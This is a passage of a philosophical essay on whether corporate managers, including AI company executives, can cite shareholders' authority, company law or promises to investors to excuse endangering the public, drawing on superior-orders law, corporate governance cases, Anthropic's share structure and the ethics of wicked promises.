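Soldiers have a better claim to Hobbes's defence than managers do, because a soldier who disobeys may go to prison. The German military penal code of 1872 came close to adopting that defence. Under section 47, if carrying out an order broke the criminal law, the superior who gave it was solely responsible, unless the subordinate had exceeded the order or knew that its purpose was criminal.

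The German supreme court applied that rule in Leipzig in 1921, in two cases about hospital ships. It acquitted Karl Neumann, a submarine commander who had sunk the *Dover Castle* on orders from the German admiralty that he believed were lawful. A few weeks later it convicted two officers of another submarine, which had sunk the *Llandovery Castle* and then fired on the survivors in their lifeboats. Their commander had ordered the firing, but the judges held that anybody would have known such an order was illegal.

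After the Second World War the Allies adopted a stricter rule. Article 8 of the Nuremberg Charter (1945) provides that acting on the orders of a government or a superior does not free a defendant from responsibility, although the tribunal may consider the orders when deciding the punishment. In 1950 the United Nations' International Law Commission restated the rule as Nuremberg Principle IV, under which an order does not relieve a person of responsibility if a moral choice was in fact possible for him.

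The Rome Statute of 1998, which set up the International Criminal Court, brought back a narrow defence. Under article 33, a defendant who followed an order escapes responsibility only if he was legally obliged to obey, he did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so the defence applies mainly to war crimes.

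Under article 8 the order is only mitigation, so the defendant is still guilty but may receive a lighter sentence. Principle IV leaves room for an excuse when a man has a gun to his head, but that excuse rests on the threat rather than the order. Article 33 also provides an excuse, based on an understandable mistake about the law. None of the three treats the order as a justification, because the act remains unlawful and the superior who ordered it can still go to prison. Hobbes went further than all three, claiming that the actor had committed no breach and so had nothing to excuse.

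The plant's manager would fail every part of the Rome Statute's test. His duty to obey covered only lawful instructions, and he could have resigned. He had the figures, so he knew what he was doing. Risking 500 lives to save one person $2 million is obviously wrong, even to someone without legal training. These rules were written for atrocities, and obedience might excuse more when less is at stake, but five expected deaths are still serious.

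People further down a company have a better case. A junior tester at an AI company may sign off on one evaluation because her manager tells her that another team has covered the dangerous capabilities. If that is false and she had no reason to doubt it, her position resembles Neumann's. The chief executive's position does not, because the chief executive receives all the teams' results.

### Delegation and blame

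Companies can make a wrong feel like nobody's. Two experiments have measured how much delegation contributes to this.

John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber reported the first in *Self-Interest through Delegation* (2010). In the basic version, participants repeatedly decided how much of $10 to share with a recipient who had no say. In other versions they hired agents to decide for them, and the agents earned money by being hired. Recipients got significantly less when agents made the decisions, and in many cases got close to nothing. A participant who wanted to keep everything never had to choose to share nothing himself, because he could stay with an agent who had paid him well and drop one who had given more of his money to the recipient.

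*Shifting the Blame* (2012), by Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher, reports an experiment on who gets blamed for a delegated decision. In groups of four, the first player could give everyone 5 points, or give 9 points each to himself and the second player and 1 point each to the other two. He could also let the second player decide. One of the other two could then pay to take points away from the rest of the group, which served as a measure of blame. They mostly punished whoever had made the unfair choice. First players who delegated were punished much less than those who chose the unfair split themselves, and players delegated more often when they knew they could be punished.

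In this experiment, blame shifted from the person who delegated the decision to the person who made it. Hobbes's theory would shift it the other way, so the result does not help the plant's manager, though it might help the owner. The comparison is inexact, because the second player was free to choose the fair split and the manager had an order. The experiment's stakes were also tiny compared with a person's life.

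Even a perfect match with the plant would show only whom people blame, and people can be wrong about who is to blame. Someone who keeps hiring the stingiest agent he can find knows the agent will be stingy, and on Blomberg's view he may be fully blameworthy for what the agent does, even if the recipients treat him leniently.

Investors in a frontier AI company are in a similar position. They can put their money into whichever company promises to release its models fastest, without having to tell anyone to shorten a safety test. An executive who shortens one can then say he was only serving the investors, and they can say they only bought shares.

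Hobbes would not have excused the executive so readily. He says that when many people give one representative unlimited authority, each of them is the author of everything he does. That would make a teacher whose pension fund holds a few shares the author of a catastrophe. If they limit his authority, each is the author of no more than they commissioned. Hobbes also expects an actor to show his authority on demand, and says that if the authority is feigned, only the actor is bound by what was done. An executive who relies on Hobbes would therefore have to say which investor told him to cut the test short, and in most cases no investor did.

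## The view that shareholders are not the managers' principals

Shareholders rarely order an executive to put the public at risk, partly because company law gives them no right to. They elect directors, who appoint executives, but neither ordinarily has to follow shareholders' instructions. Some lawyers and philosophers conclude that shareholders are not the managers' principals. If they are right, the argument's second step is mistaken, because it traces a manager's authority back to shareholders who never gave it.

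### Who can give directors orders

The leading English case is *Automatic Self-Cleansing Filter Syndicate v Cuninghame* (1906). Holders of 1,502 of the company's 2,700 shares voted to sell its business, and the directors refused because they thought the terms were poor. The company's articles, its internal constitution, put the directors in charge of management and let shareholders overrule them only by a three-quarters majority. The Court of Appeal sided with the directors. Every shareholder had accepted the articles, including the minority who opposed the sale, so a bare majority could not treat the directors as its own agents.

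Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where section 141(a) of the corporation law puts the board in charge of a company's business unless the law or the company's charter provides otherwise. In 1989 Time was about to combine with Warner when Paramount offered Time's shareholders cash for their shares, eventually $200 each. Time's board rejected the offer without asking the shareholders, and the Delaware courts allowed it to do so. The trial judge, William Allen, wrote that directors running a firm need not follow the wishes of the holders of most of its shares.

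Directors also owe their duties mainly to the company. In *Percival v Wright* (1902), some shareholders sold their shares to the directors, who did not mention that they were negotiating to sell the whole company at a higher price. The judge refused to undo the sales because the directors had no duty to tell individual shareholders about the negotiations. Later courts have made exceptions, and Delaware judges often speak of duties to the company and its shareholders together. But a shareholder who sues over a careless board decision normally sues on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company.

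The American Law Institute's third Restatement of agency concludes in a comment that directors are agents of neither the shareholders who elect them nor the company. Executives below the board are agents, but of the company. The legal scholar Robert Clark had made similar points in *Agency Costs versus Fiduciary Duties* (1985), where he wrote that an experienced corporate lawyer would find it odd to hear economists call managers the agents of investors. Clark accepted that managers have fiduciary duties, but he thought that the law sets most of them in advance and that shareholders and managers do not bargain over them.

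A chief executive can therefore truthfully say that he has a duty to serve shareholders' interests, but usually not that they told him what to do or that he would have had to obey them if they had.

### Boatright and the Berle–Dodd exchange

In *Fiduciary Duties and the Shareholder-Management Relation* (1994), the business ethicist John Boatright asks why managers should owe shareholders a special duty. He rejects the two usual answers, that shareholders own the company and that they have a contract or agency relation with its managers.

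The ownership answer suits the plant's sole owner better than it suits shareholders in a listed company. A shareholder owns a share, which comes with a vote, any dividends the board declares and part of whatever remains if the company closes. It does not entitle her to use the company's factories or equipment. Even full ownership would not be enough to establish a fiduciary duty, since people own many things that nobody has a fiduciary duty to look after.

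The agency answer has a different weakness, because an agent agrees to act for someone and under that person's control. Most shareholders buy their shares from other shareholders, never deal with the managers and cannot direct them. Some economists describe the firm as a web of contracts, but Boatright, citing Clark, replies that they use this description to explain how firms behave and do not claim that these "contracts" create obligations.

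Shareholders who dislike how managers treat them can sell their shares. The economist Oliver Williamson pointed out that this protects individual investors but not shareholders as a class, because each seller needs a buyer. That is a good reason for the law to protect shareholders, but it concerns what kind of law works well. Boatright thinks managers' fiduciary duty to shareholders rests on reasons of this sort, and that the lawyers Adolf Berle and Merrick Dodd had already established this in the 1930s.

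Berle argued in 1931 that managers hold all their powers for the benefit of the shareholders. Dodd replied the following year that the law allows and encourages business mainly because it serves the community, so managers might properly think of themselves as serving employees and the public too. Berle objected on practical grounds that weakening the duty to shareholders before anyone could offer a clear and enforceable set of duties to other people would leave managers answering to nobody.

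So Berle defended the duty by pointing to its effects, much as Dodd attacked it. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), he and the economist Gardiner Means even argued that shareholders who had given up control had also given up the right to have the company run solely for them. In 1954 he conceded that Dodd had won the argument, at least for the time being.

### The board as an authority of its own

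*A Team Production Theory of Corporate Law* (1999), by the legal scholars Margaret Blair and Lynn Stout, offers an account of where directors' authority comes from if not from shareholders. Suppose an engineer spends ten years learning the quirks of one chemical plant, a bank pays for equipment that no other plant could use, and shareholders put up the rest of the money. None of them can easily take back what they put in, and nobody can tell how much of the profit each produced. If they agree in advance how to split the profit, each has a reason to slack off. If they wait to divide it, they will waste time and money fighting over it.

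Blair and Stout's solution is for all members of the corporate team to give up control to a board that belongs to none of them. The board decides what the company does and how to divide the proceeds, and because it is independent, the members can safely commit themselves to the company. On this view, shareholders are one group within the team, and the directors resemble trustees for the whole enterprise.

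Stephen Bainbridge calls his rival theory director primacy. He agrees that directors are not the shareholders' agents, but he thinks they should still aim to make shareholders richer, because that is the bargain on which shareholders invest. He justifies the board's power by arguing that a large company cannot run by consensus. Its thousands of shareholders have different information and want different things, so someone must be able to make binding decisions. Bainbridge quotes a New York court, which held in 1918 that a board's powers are "original and undelegated".

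Both theories give directors an authority that does not come from shareholders, and so might include permissions that shareholders lack, but it covers only people who have joined the enterprise. The engineer, the bank and the shareholders accepted the board's decisions when they took the job, made the loan or bought the shares. If two companies appoint an arbitrator to settle a dispute, both must accept the result, but the arbitrator cannot settle a passer-by's claim against either of them. The plant's neighbours are in the passer-by's position. A few of them might work at the plant or have built a business around it, and Blair and Stout could count those as members of the team, but accepting the board's decisions about wages does not mean accepting a 1 in 100 chance of death.

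### Principals in economic substance

Many scholars think this view mistakes legal form for practice. In *The End of History for Corporate Law* (2001), Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman wrote that the view that company law should mainly try to increase long-term shareholder value no longer had any serious competitor. Shareholders can't give executives orders, but executives still have reason to please them. Shareholders can replace the directors or sell to a bidder who will, and many executives receive much of their pay in shares. In 2021 Engine No. 1, an investment fund with about 0.02 per cent of ExxonMobil's shares, persuaded enough other shareholders to elect three of its candidates to the board.

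This is a persuasive account of how companies behave, and it seems to rescue the argument's second step. If shareholders are principals in substance, managers get from them whatever a principal can give, and the nemo dat principle applies as before.

The word "principal" has a broad sense in *The Anatomy of Corporate Law*, where Hansmann, Kraakman and their co-authors say that an agency problem arises whenever one party's welfare depends on what another party does. By that definition, the plant's neighbours are also its manager's principals, and they depend on him more than most shareholders depend on any executive. The definition identifies people the law may need to protect, but it does not imply that they have authorised anything. An executive who is the shareholders' agent only in this sense has therefore received no permission from them.

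Hansmann and Kraakman's case for concentrating on shareholders is that contracts and regulation protect outsiders better than company law can, not that outsiders' interests matter less than shareholders'. The case therefore depends on regulators providing that protection.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a test case for both sides of this dispute because it has sold shares to the public while giving public shareholders very little control. It priced its initial offering at $83 a share on 18 November 2026 and expected trading to begin the next day (Anthropic, 2026). According to The Tech Portal, the sale raised $81.3 billion and was the largest on record. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's five classes of stock as part of a "novel capital and corporate governance structure".

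| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Right to share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors, currently four of seven | No |
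| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |

The founders' majority does not shrink when the company issues more stock. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an article on the final prospectus, reports that the company recalculates the Class F share's votes each time so that they equal 50.1 per cent of the total. The seven founders decide by majority how to cast those votes, so the chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not control them alone. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder also has 1.6 per cent of the total vote through ordinary Class A shares. If all seven voted the same way, these shares would add about 11 points, giving them roughly 61 per cent.

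The public shareholders could not outvote the founders. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes Anthropic's warning that Class A holders generally cannot affect the result of any vote "regardless of how they vote". But if the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes generally follow the Class A vote, so the public could decide a question on which the founders were split.

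The arrangement can also end. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, the company takes back the Class F share for nothing after a further 450 days. Class A holders would then decide general matters and elect the directors the trust does not choose. But the board would by then be harder to replace because, as KSL reports, its members would serve staggered three-year terms.

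The trust is even further removed from the investors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company's status as a public benefit corporation lets directors weigh the public's interests against shareholders' returns, but that the founders did not think this was enough. The trust's members have no financial stake and elect their own successors. They cannot run the company or dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but they choose most of the directors, who can. It is unclear how secure the trust is. Before the listing, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found nothing in the company's charter that would let other shareholders override it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the later filing as letting the founders override the trust if the employees join them.

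Anthropic's Class A holders are therefore poor candidates for the managers' principals in the legal sense. They cannot instruct the directors and, unlike most shareholders, cannot replace them. The company has also warned them, in a draft of the filing quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, that the structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their short-, medium- or long-term financial interests.

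An executive at Anthropic who cut a safety test short could hardly claim that public shareholders had left him no choice. If he were a founder, he would be one of seven people who control most of the votes, and his own holdings would be worth billions. Pleading a duty to shareholders would then be close to pleading a duty to himself and his colleagues. This control also lets the founders refuse investors who want a faster release, which was the purpose of the structure, but it does not guarantee that they will want to.

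Investors could still put pressure on him without votes. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and $70.7 billion of that falls due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). It had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it doesn't need to raise money immediately. But with commitments that large, it may have to ask investors for more money, and a falling share price would make that harder. This is the best evidence for treating Anthropic's investors as principals in substance.

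OpenAI had already shown how strong such pressure can be. Before its 2025 restructuring, a non-profit board controlled the company, and OpenAI told investors that its mission took precedence over profit. Fortune (2026) likens this arrangement to that of Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board could defy its owner, Unilever, and was hard to remove. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

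The investors had no formal say in any of this. Hansmann and Kraakman's supporters can fairly point out that the investors got the outcome they wanted, although the pressure that forced it came mostly from employees, many of whom held equity. Since the restructuring, OpenAI's non-profit foundation has appointed the operating company's directors, so shareholders there still do not choose the board.

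Neither form of pressure permits anyone to wrong the public, because neither Microsoft nor OpenAI's employees could waive the public's claims. Investors who can cut off a company's money can make it hard for an executive to fulfill his duties to the public, as a kidnapper can make it hard for a bank manager to keep the safe shut. The pressure might reduce the executive's blame for giving in.

### What the company itself could permit

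A manager who accepts that shareholders are not his principals may say that the company is his principal instead. He is legally right, since executives are the company's agents. He then has to explain how the company came to have a permission that its shareholders lack.

Suppose the plant's owner incorporates her business on Tuesday. She fills in a short form, pays a small fee and becomes the sole shareholder of Valve Ltd, which now employs the manager. On Monday she was not permitted to leave the worn valve in place. If the company may leave it there on Wednesday, she has removed the claims of 500 people by filling in a form they knew nothing about. Hardly anyone would accept that. If incorporating gave owners this permission, every owner who wanted it would set up a company.

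The company might have received its permissions from its founders and investors, who could give it only those they had themselves, or from the state that registered it. In the *Dartmouth College* case of 1819, Chief Justice John Marshall described a corporation as an artificial being that has only the properties its charter gives it. A modern charter gives very little that would help the manager. Delaware lets people form a company for any lawful business, and the officials who register it do not check whether its valves are sound. The state also lets the company own property, make contracts and be sued, which it needs to run a plant, but none of this permits it to endanger anybody.

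Philosophers such as Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that organisations can be agents in their own right, with beliefs and aims that are more than the sum of their members'. But if a company is a moral agent, it has moral duties too, including a duty not to endanger its neighbours for money, so its agency would not by itself free it from the limits on its members' permissions. It may even have fewer permissions than a human being. We let people favour themselves when their own lives are at stake, as with the owner standing next to the failed valve, but a company has no life to lose in that sense. Its bankruptcy can hurt many people, and their losses matter, but as harm to them rather than to the company.

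Some directors may prefer to say that they have no principal at all, as Bainbridge's theory and the Restatement's comment suggest. That would leave them worse off, because a director whose powers are original and undelegated can't use the hired hand's defence that he acts for someone else. His decision to leave the valve alone is his own. The argument against him is also shorter, because it rests only on the public's claims and no longer includes the steps about what investors can pass on. To resist it, he would have to show that his office itself gives him permission. A judge has a better claim to such a permission than a director has, because a board has no authority over outsiders.

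### Whether a public-policy duty carries permissions

Boatright's account gives managers a better possible source of permission than the others. If the duty to shareholders comes from public policy, the state imposes it, and the state has an authority over the plant's neighbours that no investor has. A duty that the state imposes for everyone's benefit might include permissions, as an ambulance driver's duty to reach patients quickly comes with permission to exceed the speed limit.

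The ambulance driver's permission has limits that come from its purpose. It covers driving to a man with a heart attack but not driving to collect lunch, and even on the way to the patient she may not drive through a crowd. The public reasons for a duty to shareholders are that it stops managers from stealing, gives them a fairly clear goal and encourages people to invest. Replacing the valve interferes with none of these, because a manager who does so has not stolen anything or lost sight of his goal, and few people would stop investing in chemical companies because their managers maintain the equipment.

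A defender could say that a rule sometimes works only if people follow it without asking whether its purpose applies today. Berle worried about this because managers who may serve anyone can justify almost anything, and a judge cannot easily tell a generous manager from a lazy one. But a manager who repairs the valve is keeping a definite duty that others can check, unlike one who gives the owner's money to causes he likes. Lawmakers have not treated the duty to shareholders as absolute either. Boatright notes that at least 28 American states had adopted rules on directors' consideration of people other than shareholders.

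A legislature could study an industry, conclude that cheaper chemicals save more lives than extra caution would, and order managers to maximise returns within stated safety limits. A manager who followed that order would have much the same permission as a good licence might give him, limited to the risks the legislature had considered. Section 141(a) contains no such order. It settles whether the board or the shareholders will run the company, and was not meant to address how much danger the company may put other people in.

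## Whether a promise to serve investors binds when keeping it wrongs others

A manager who finds no permission in company law may still say that he promised to look after the investors' interests. Most people think we should keep promises even when it is inconvenient. If his promise outweighs the public's claims, the argument's fifth step fails.

### Herod's oath and the highwaymen

In the Gospel of Mark, a girl's dancing so pleases King Herod that he swears to give her anything she asks for, up to half his kingdom. On her mother's advice she asks for the head of John the Baptist. Herod is sorry, but he has sworn in front of his guests, so he orders the execution.

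In the thirteenth-century *Summa Theologiae*, Thomas Aquinas thought Herod's oath could have been lawful when he swore it, since the girl might have asked for something decent, but that it was wrong to keep it once she asked for a killing. He contrasted this with an oath to commit adultery, which is a sin to swear in the first place. Aquinas also considered Jephthah, who vowed to sacrifice whatever came out of his house to meet him, and whose daughter came out. He repeated Jerome's judgement that Jephthah was foolish to make the vow and wicked to keep it.

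Most managers are more like Herod than like the adulterer, because their promise to serve investors is innocent when they make it. It becomes a problem only when, say, a valve wears out or a safety test goes badly, and keeping the promise would wrong others. Aquinas would tell them not to keep it in that way, but this leaves open whether the investors would then have a complaint.

In the 1725 English case *Everet v Williams*, John Everet sued Joseph Williams, his partner in highway robbery, for cheating him of his share. Everet's lawyers described the robberies as ordinary business dealings. The court dismissed the suit as scandalous and fined the solicitors £50 each.

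The dismissal does not prove that Williams had treated Everet properly. In *Holman v Johnson* (1775), Lord Mansfield explained that courts dismiss such claims for the public's sake and not to help the defendant, who may be behaving badly himself. Williams clearly should have returned the watches to their owners, but it is less clear whether he also owed Everet an apology.

### Whether a promise to do wrong binds at all

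Philosophers call a promise to do something immoral a wicked promise, which is also the title of a 1985 essay by J. E. J. Altham. On the simplest view, such a promise creates no obligation. Henry Sidgwick reported this as common opinion in the *Methods of Ethics* (1874), and argued that if wicked promises were binding, people could escape any duty by promising not to fulfil it. The plant's manager, for example, could end his duty to the neighbours by promising his brother-in-law to leave the valve alone.

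The seventeenth-century Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius argued that a promise gets its force from the promisor's power over his own conduct, and that nobody has the power to do what is unlawful in itself. This applies the nemo dat principle, that nobody can give what he does not have, to the promisor. In the philosopher Seana Shiffrin's modern version, a person who makes a promise transfers to the promisee her right to decide what she will do. She has no right to decide to commit murder, so she cannot transfer that right. Shiffrin adds that a person who makes a wicked promise does a different wrong by misrepresenting herself as taking on an obligation that she could not have.

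Other philosophers think that the promise does bind, but that a serious enough wrong always outweighs it. Smith (1997), in *A Paradox of Promising*, accepts this for promises to commit murder or theft, but shows that it creates a problem for promises to commit smaller wrongs. In Smith's example, a dean has money for one temporary teaching post. The Classics department needs the post least, but would run a fair search and hire the dean's cousin. So the dean promises the money to Classics, hoping that this will make it her duty to give it to them, which would otherwise have been wrong.

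Smith assigns illustrative moral values to the dean's options. Funding Classics is worth 2, and funding another department is worth 8. Breaking a promise subtracts 10. The result depends on whether keeping a promise adds 10 or nothing.

| What the dean does | If keeping a promise earns 10 | If keeping a promise earns nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Promises the money to Classics and pays it | 12 | 2 |
| Promises it to Classics and pays another department | −2 | −2 |
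| Makes no promise and pays Classics | 2 | 2 |
| Makes no promise and pays another department | 8 | 8 |

If keeping a promise has a value of 10, the dean's best course is to promise the money to Classics and pay it, so morality would require her to arrange her cousin's job. Smith calls this bootstrapping, and avoids it by holding that breaking a promise is bad but keeping one has no positive value. The dean should then make no promise, but if she makes one anyway she should keep it, because keeping it has a total value of 2 and breaking it −2. In a note, Smith considers going further and treating a wrongly made promise as binding only to the extent that people have relied on it.

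An executive could do the same by promising investors a June release so that he could cut short two months of safety testing. On Smith's main proposal, he should not make that promise, but if he makes it and the tests are only moderately important, he should keep it. It is also unclear why the promise should count for so little when there are many investors. If a promise to one shareholder has some weight, promises to 100,000 shareholders might together justify harms that a promise to a sole owner could not.

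*Promising to Do Wrong* offers a better solution to Smith's puzzle, using Joshua Gert's distinction between requiring and justifying strength. A reason's requiring strength is its capacity to make it wrong not to act, and its justifying strength is its capacity to make an otherwise wrong act permissible. The article proposes that a promise increases the requiring strength of the reason to do what was promised. If the promise leaves that reason's justifying strength unchanged, it can oblige a manager to do things he was already free to do, such as working late, but cannot make it permissible to endanger the neighbours, however many shareholders there are.

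Owens (2016), in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, thinks that wicked promises are binding. Suppose I promise to drive the getaway car for a bank robbery and then stay at home. I was right not to go, but he thinks it may still be fitting for me to feel guilty about letting my accomplices down, which he takes as a sign that I had an obligation to them. He compares this with the case of someone who promises a scarce drug to one group of patients and then learns that it could save more lives elsewhere. She should probably send it elsewhere, but doing so wrongs the patients she promised it to, and she has reason to ask their forgiveness.

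Owens also argues against Shiffrin. Suppose my accomplices decide I am too nervous to be useful and release me from my promise before the robbery. I should be relieved, because I can no longer wrong them by failing to turn up. But if I misrepresented anything, I did so when I promised, and their releasing me does not undo it. So the wrong I have escaped must be a different one, and Owens thinks it can only be breaking a promise that bound me.

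This argument is ingenious but not decisive. I might be relieved only because nobody will be waiting for me outside the bank. Owens can reply that we feel worse about disappointing people when we have promised them something, which is true. But gangs are good at making their members feel guilty about things they shouldn't, so the feeling is weak evidence of a real obligation.

Owens has a stronger point about which promises are void. Leaving a valve unrepaired is wrong only in some circumstances, since the plant might stand in a desert. Those who think wicked promises are void therefore have to say which circumstances void them. If they say that a promise is void whenever keeping it would wrong someone, their rule will also void many ordinary promises. I may have promised to have lunch with you and then, forgetting this, promised to help John move house at the same time. Keeping either promise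 would wrong the other person, but it is hard to believe that I have no obligation to either of you.

Even if Owens is right, the manager gains little, because he would have obligations to both the owner and the neighbours and would wrong somebody whatever he did. Owens allows that a serious promise might justify a small wrong, such as pushing past someone on the way to a bus stop, but leaving the worn valve in place is a much more serious wrong.

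Riedener and Schwind, in *The Point of Promises*, take a position between Shiffrin's and Owens's. They think a promise strengthens a reason the promisor already had to do something for the other person's sake, and they call that reason the point of the promise. In their example, Uma promises to improve Theo's chances of getting a job by killing a rival applicant. She has no obligation to kill anyone. But the point of her promise was to help Theo find work, which is a good thing to do, so he can ask her to help in some other way, such as proofreading his cover letter. If the point is itself immoral, the promise creates no obligation at all.

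This is the most convincing of these accounts, because it explains why Uma owes Theo something without including murder in what she owes. It also gives a sensible answer in the plant case. If the owner hired the manager to run a profitable plant, he still owes her one so far as he can provide it safely. If she hired him for his willingness to leave valves unrepaired, he has no duty to leave them unrepaired.

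### Whether investors' ends come already limited

A manager's promise to investors is usually vaguer than Uma's. Laby (2008), in *The Fiduciary Obligation as the Adoption of Ends*, argues that any fiduciary's core duty is to adopt the principal's ends as his own. He rejects the view of many lawyers and economists that fiduciary duties are only the terms the parties would have negotiated with unlimited time and money.

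Laby bases his account on Immanuel Kant's distinction between perfect and imperfect duties. A perfect duty is specific and usually forbids something, such as making a promise you know you cannot keep. An imperfect duty requires a person to adopt an end, such as other people's happiness, but leaves open how and how far to pursue it. Laby treats a fiduciary's duty as imperfect. A lawyer must try to win for her client, but she can lose the case without failing in her duty, whereas a roofer who does not finish the roof has not done his job.

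Laby finds the same structure in *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919). Henry Ford had withheld a special dividend, saying he wanted to raise wages and lower prices. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled that directors may choose the means of making a profit for shareholders but may not replace profit with another end. *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968) shows how wide the choice of means can be. A shareholder complained that the Chicago Cubs were losing money because their owner refused to install lights for night baseball. The court sided with the owner, partly because keeping the neighbourhood from deteriorating could be good for the company.

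Laby writes that fiduciaries must be "indifferent to overall consequences" that would normally affect what a person does, and compares them in this respect to parents, spouses and friends. The comparison does not support a manager who wrongs others to serve investors. A mother may spend money on her son's piano lessons without asking whether it would do more good elsewhere, but she may not steal another child's medicine for him.

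Laby derives the fiduciary's duty from a duty that Kant himself limited. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant wrote that we should make other people's ends our own provided that these are not immoral. The limit follows from the distinction between the two kinds of duty. The manager can promote the owner's profits in many ways, so he can always fulfil his duty to promote them without breaking the specific duty not to endanger the neighbours.

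Managers can have a duty to serve only some of their investors' wants, even though some investors really do want profit at any cost. Under agency law, an agent should interpret instructions according to what the principal would reasonably want, and the plant's owner has made clear that she wants the valve left alone. But knowing what she wants does not settle whether someone else can have a duty to do it. A butler may know that his employer would like a rival poisoned, but his duty of loyalty does not include poisoning the rival.

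If this is right, a manager who repairs the valve has not broken his fiduciary duty, and the owner has nothing to forgive. The fiduciary's general duty then differs from the getaway driver's promise, and Owens's view matters mainly when a manager has promised investors something more specific.

### What an executive owes investors when he stops

Suppose an AI company has spent $400 million of its investors' money on a new model. Tests show that it can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, and the engineers cannot reliably prevent this. The chief executive decides not to release it. His decision harms the investors, who lose a great deal of money, but it does not wrong them if they were never entitled to a dangerous release.

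The manager still owes investors his other duties. If Riedener and Schwind are right, he should look for another way to serve the investment's legitimate purpose. He might sell a less capable version of the product, use the same computers for medical research, or stop spending and preserve the remaining cash. He should tell the board promptly, and he must not sell his own shares before the news is public.

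The case for compensation is stronger if he made a definite promise. Suppose he persuaded a fund to invest $50 million by assuring it in writing that the model would be on sale by June, and the fund's stake would have been worth $150 million after the release. Contract lawyers distinguish expectation damages, which put the promisee where performance would have put her, from reliance damages, which return her to where she was before she relied on the promise. Expectation damages here would give the fund the proceeds of a release that the company was not permitted to make. Reliance damages of up to $50 million are easier to defend, because the fund invested on the basis of his promise.

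The idea that reliance matters more than the promise itself is old. Smith mentions the French jurist François de Connan (1508–51), who held that a promise creates no obligation unless somebody relies on it.

It is also hard to say who should compensate the fund. If the company pays, the other shareholders bear the cost of an assurance they did not give. It would be fairer for the executive to pay, since he promised a date without knowing whether the model would be safe by then. But making executives personally liable whenever they stopped a release would encourage them to go ahead. It would be better to make them liable for the rash promise, so that an executive who made no such promise could stop a release without paying anybody.

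Investors who knew beforehand that the company might stop have much less to complain about. A shareholder who bought into Anthropic after it warned of such decisions, and then lost money when it delayed a model, would have got what the company offered.

An investor warned only that the technology is dangerous might say that he accepted a risk of disaster, not a risk that the company would become too afraid to proceed. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson would probably have little sympathy for him. She held that a promise to join a terrorist plot does not bind, because the person who accepts it is at fault. But she thought a promise to lend a book might bind even if the book turned out to belong to someone else, since the borrower might not have known.

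Owens objects that working out how to keep a promise is usually the promisor's job. If a friend who will be in Australia all year promises to be my best man, I may wonder how he will manage it, but I do nothing wrong by accepting. An AI investor can likewise say that he trusted the company to find a safe way to build the model. This fairly answers the charge that he was at fault. But by his own account he was relying on a safe way being possible, so he can hardly object if the company looks for one, fails and stops.

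The investor's remaining complaints would be about how the company behaved. If the executive saw the test results in January and kept raising money until June, people who invested in those months have a serious grievance. So do investors whose executive invents a safety problem to hide a commercial failure.

### Contracts that make stopping expensive

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981) sets out American contract law's rules on promises to do wrong. Under section 192, a promise to commit a tort is unenforceable on grounds of public policy. In other cases, section 178 says that courts will not enforce a promise if legislation makes it unenforceable, or if a public policy against enforcing it clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. Courts weigh the parties' justified expectations and what they would lose without enforcement against the strength of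 the policy, how serious and deliberate the misconduct was, and how directly it is connected with the term in dispute.

If the plant's owner had put her instruction in the manager's contract, she could not collect damages from him for repairing the valve, provided that leaving it would have been a tort. This rule helps an AI company less, because the promises that make stopping expensive are mostly promises to pay money. A loan agreement may contain conditions called covenants, such as keeping revenue above a certain level, and a lender can often demand early repayment if the borrower breaks one. A company may also have agreed to pay for computing power whether it uses it or not. These obligations can be large, as with Anthropic's $900 billion of commitments.

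A contract to pay a cloud provider does not require anyone to commit a tort, so courts will normally enforce it. The connection between paying the provider and releasing a dangerous model is too indirect for section 178 to apply. An executive may therefore be right that his company cannot afford to stop. But the contract obliges the company to pay, but not to earn the money in any particular way. Similarly, a man who loses his job still has a duty to pay his mortgage, but that duty does not permit him to burgle his neighbours.

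A contract that required release on a fixed date, whatever the tests showed, would be easier to challenge. Even then, a judge would look for the public policy in statutes and earlier decisions, and few of these yet establish when an AI company must delay a model. Section 192 would help if the release were a tort, but that may be impossible to prove before anyone is hurt.

The law also gives less protection to a company that stops voluntarily than to one that the government stops. Under section 264 of the same *Restatement*, a government order that makes performance impracticable can excuse a party from its contract. A company that had promised a model to a customer might therefore owe no damages if a regulator forbade the release, but would probably owe them if its own board made the same decision for the same reasons. This is a drawback of leaving such decisions to companies.

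Companies can reduce the cost of a safety pause when they negotiate contracts. A loan agreement could suspend its revenue covenant during a pause, and a computing contract could let the buyer resell unneeded capacity. Lenders and suppliers would presumably charge more for such terms. An executive who refuses to pay for them, and signs commitments he can meet only by releasing early, has made it harder for himself to stop. Smith argues that we should judge making and keeping a promise as one sequence of acts. By that standard, the executive may already have done wrong when he signed.

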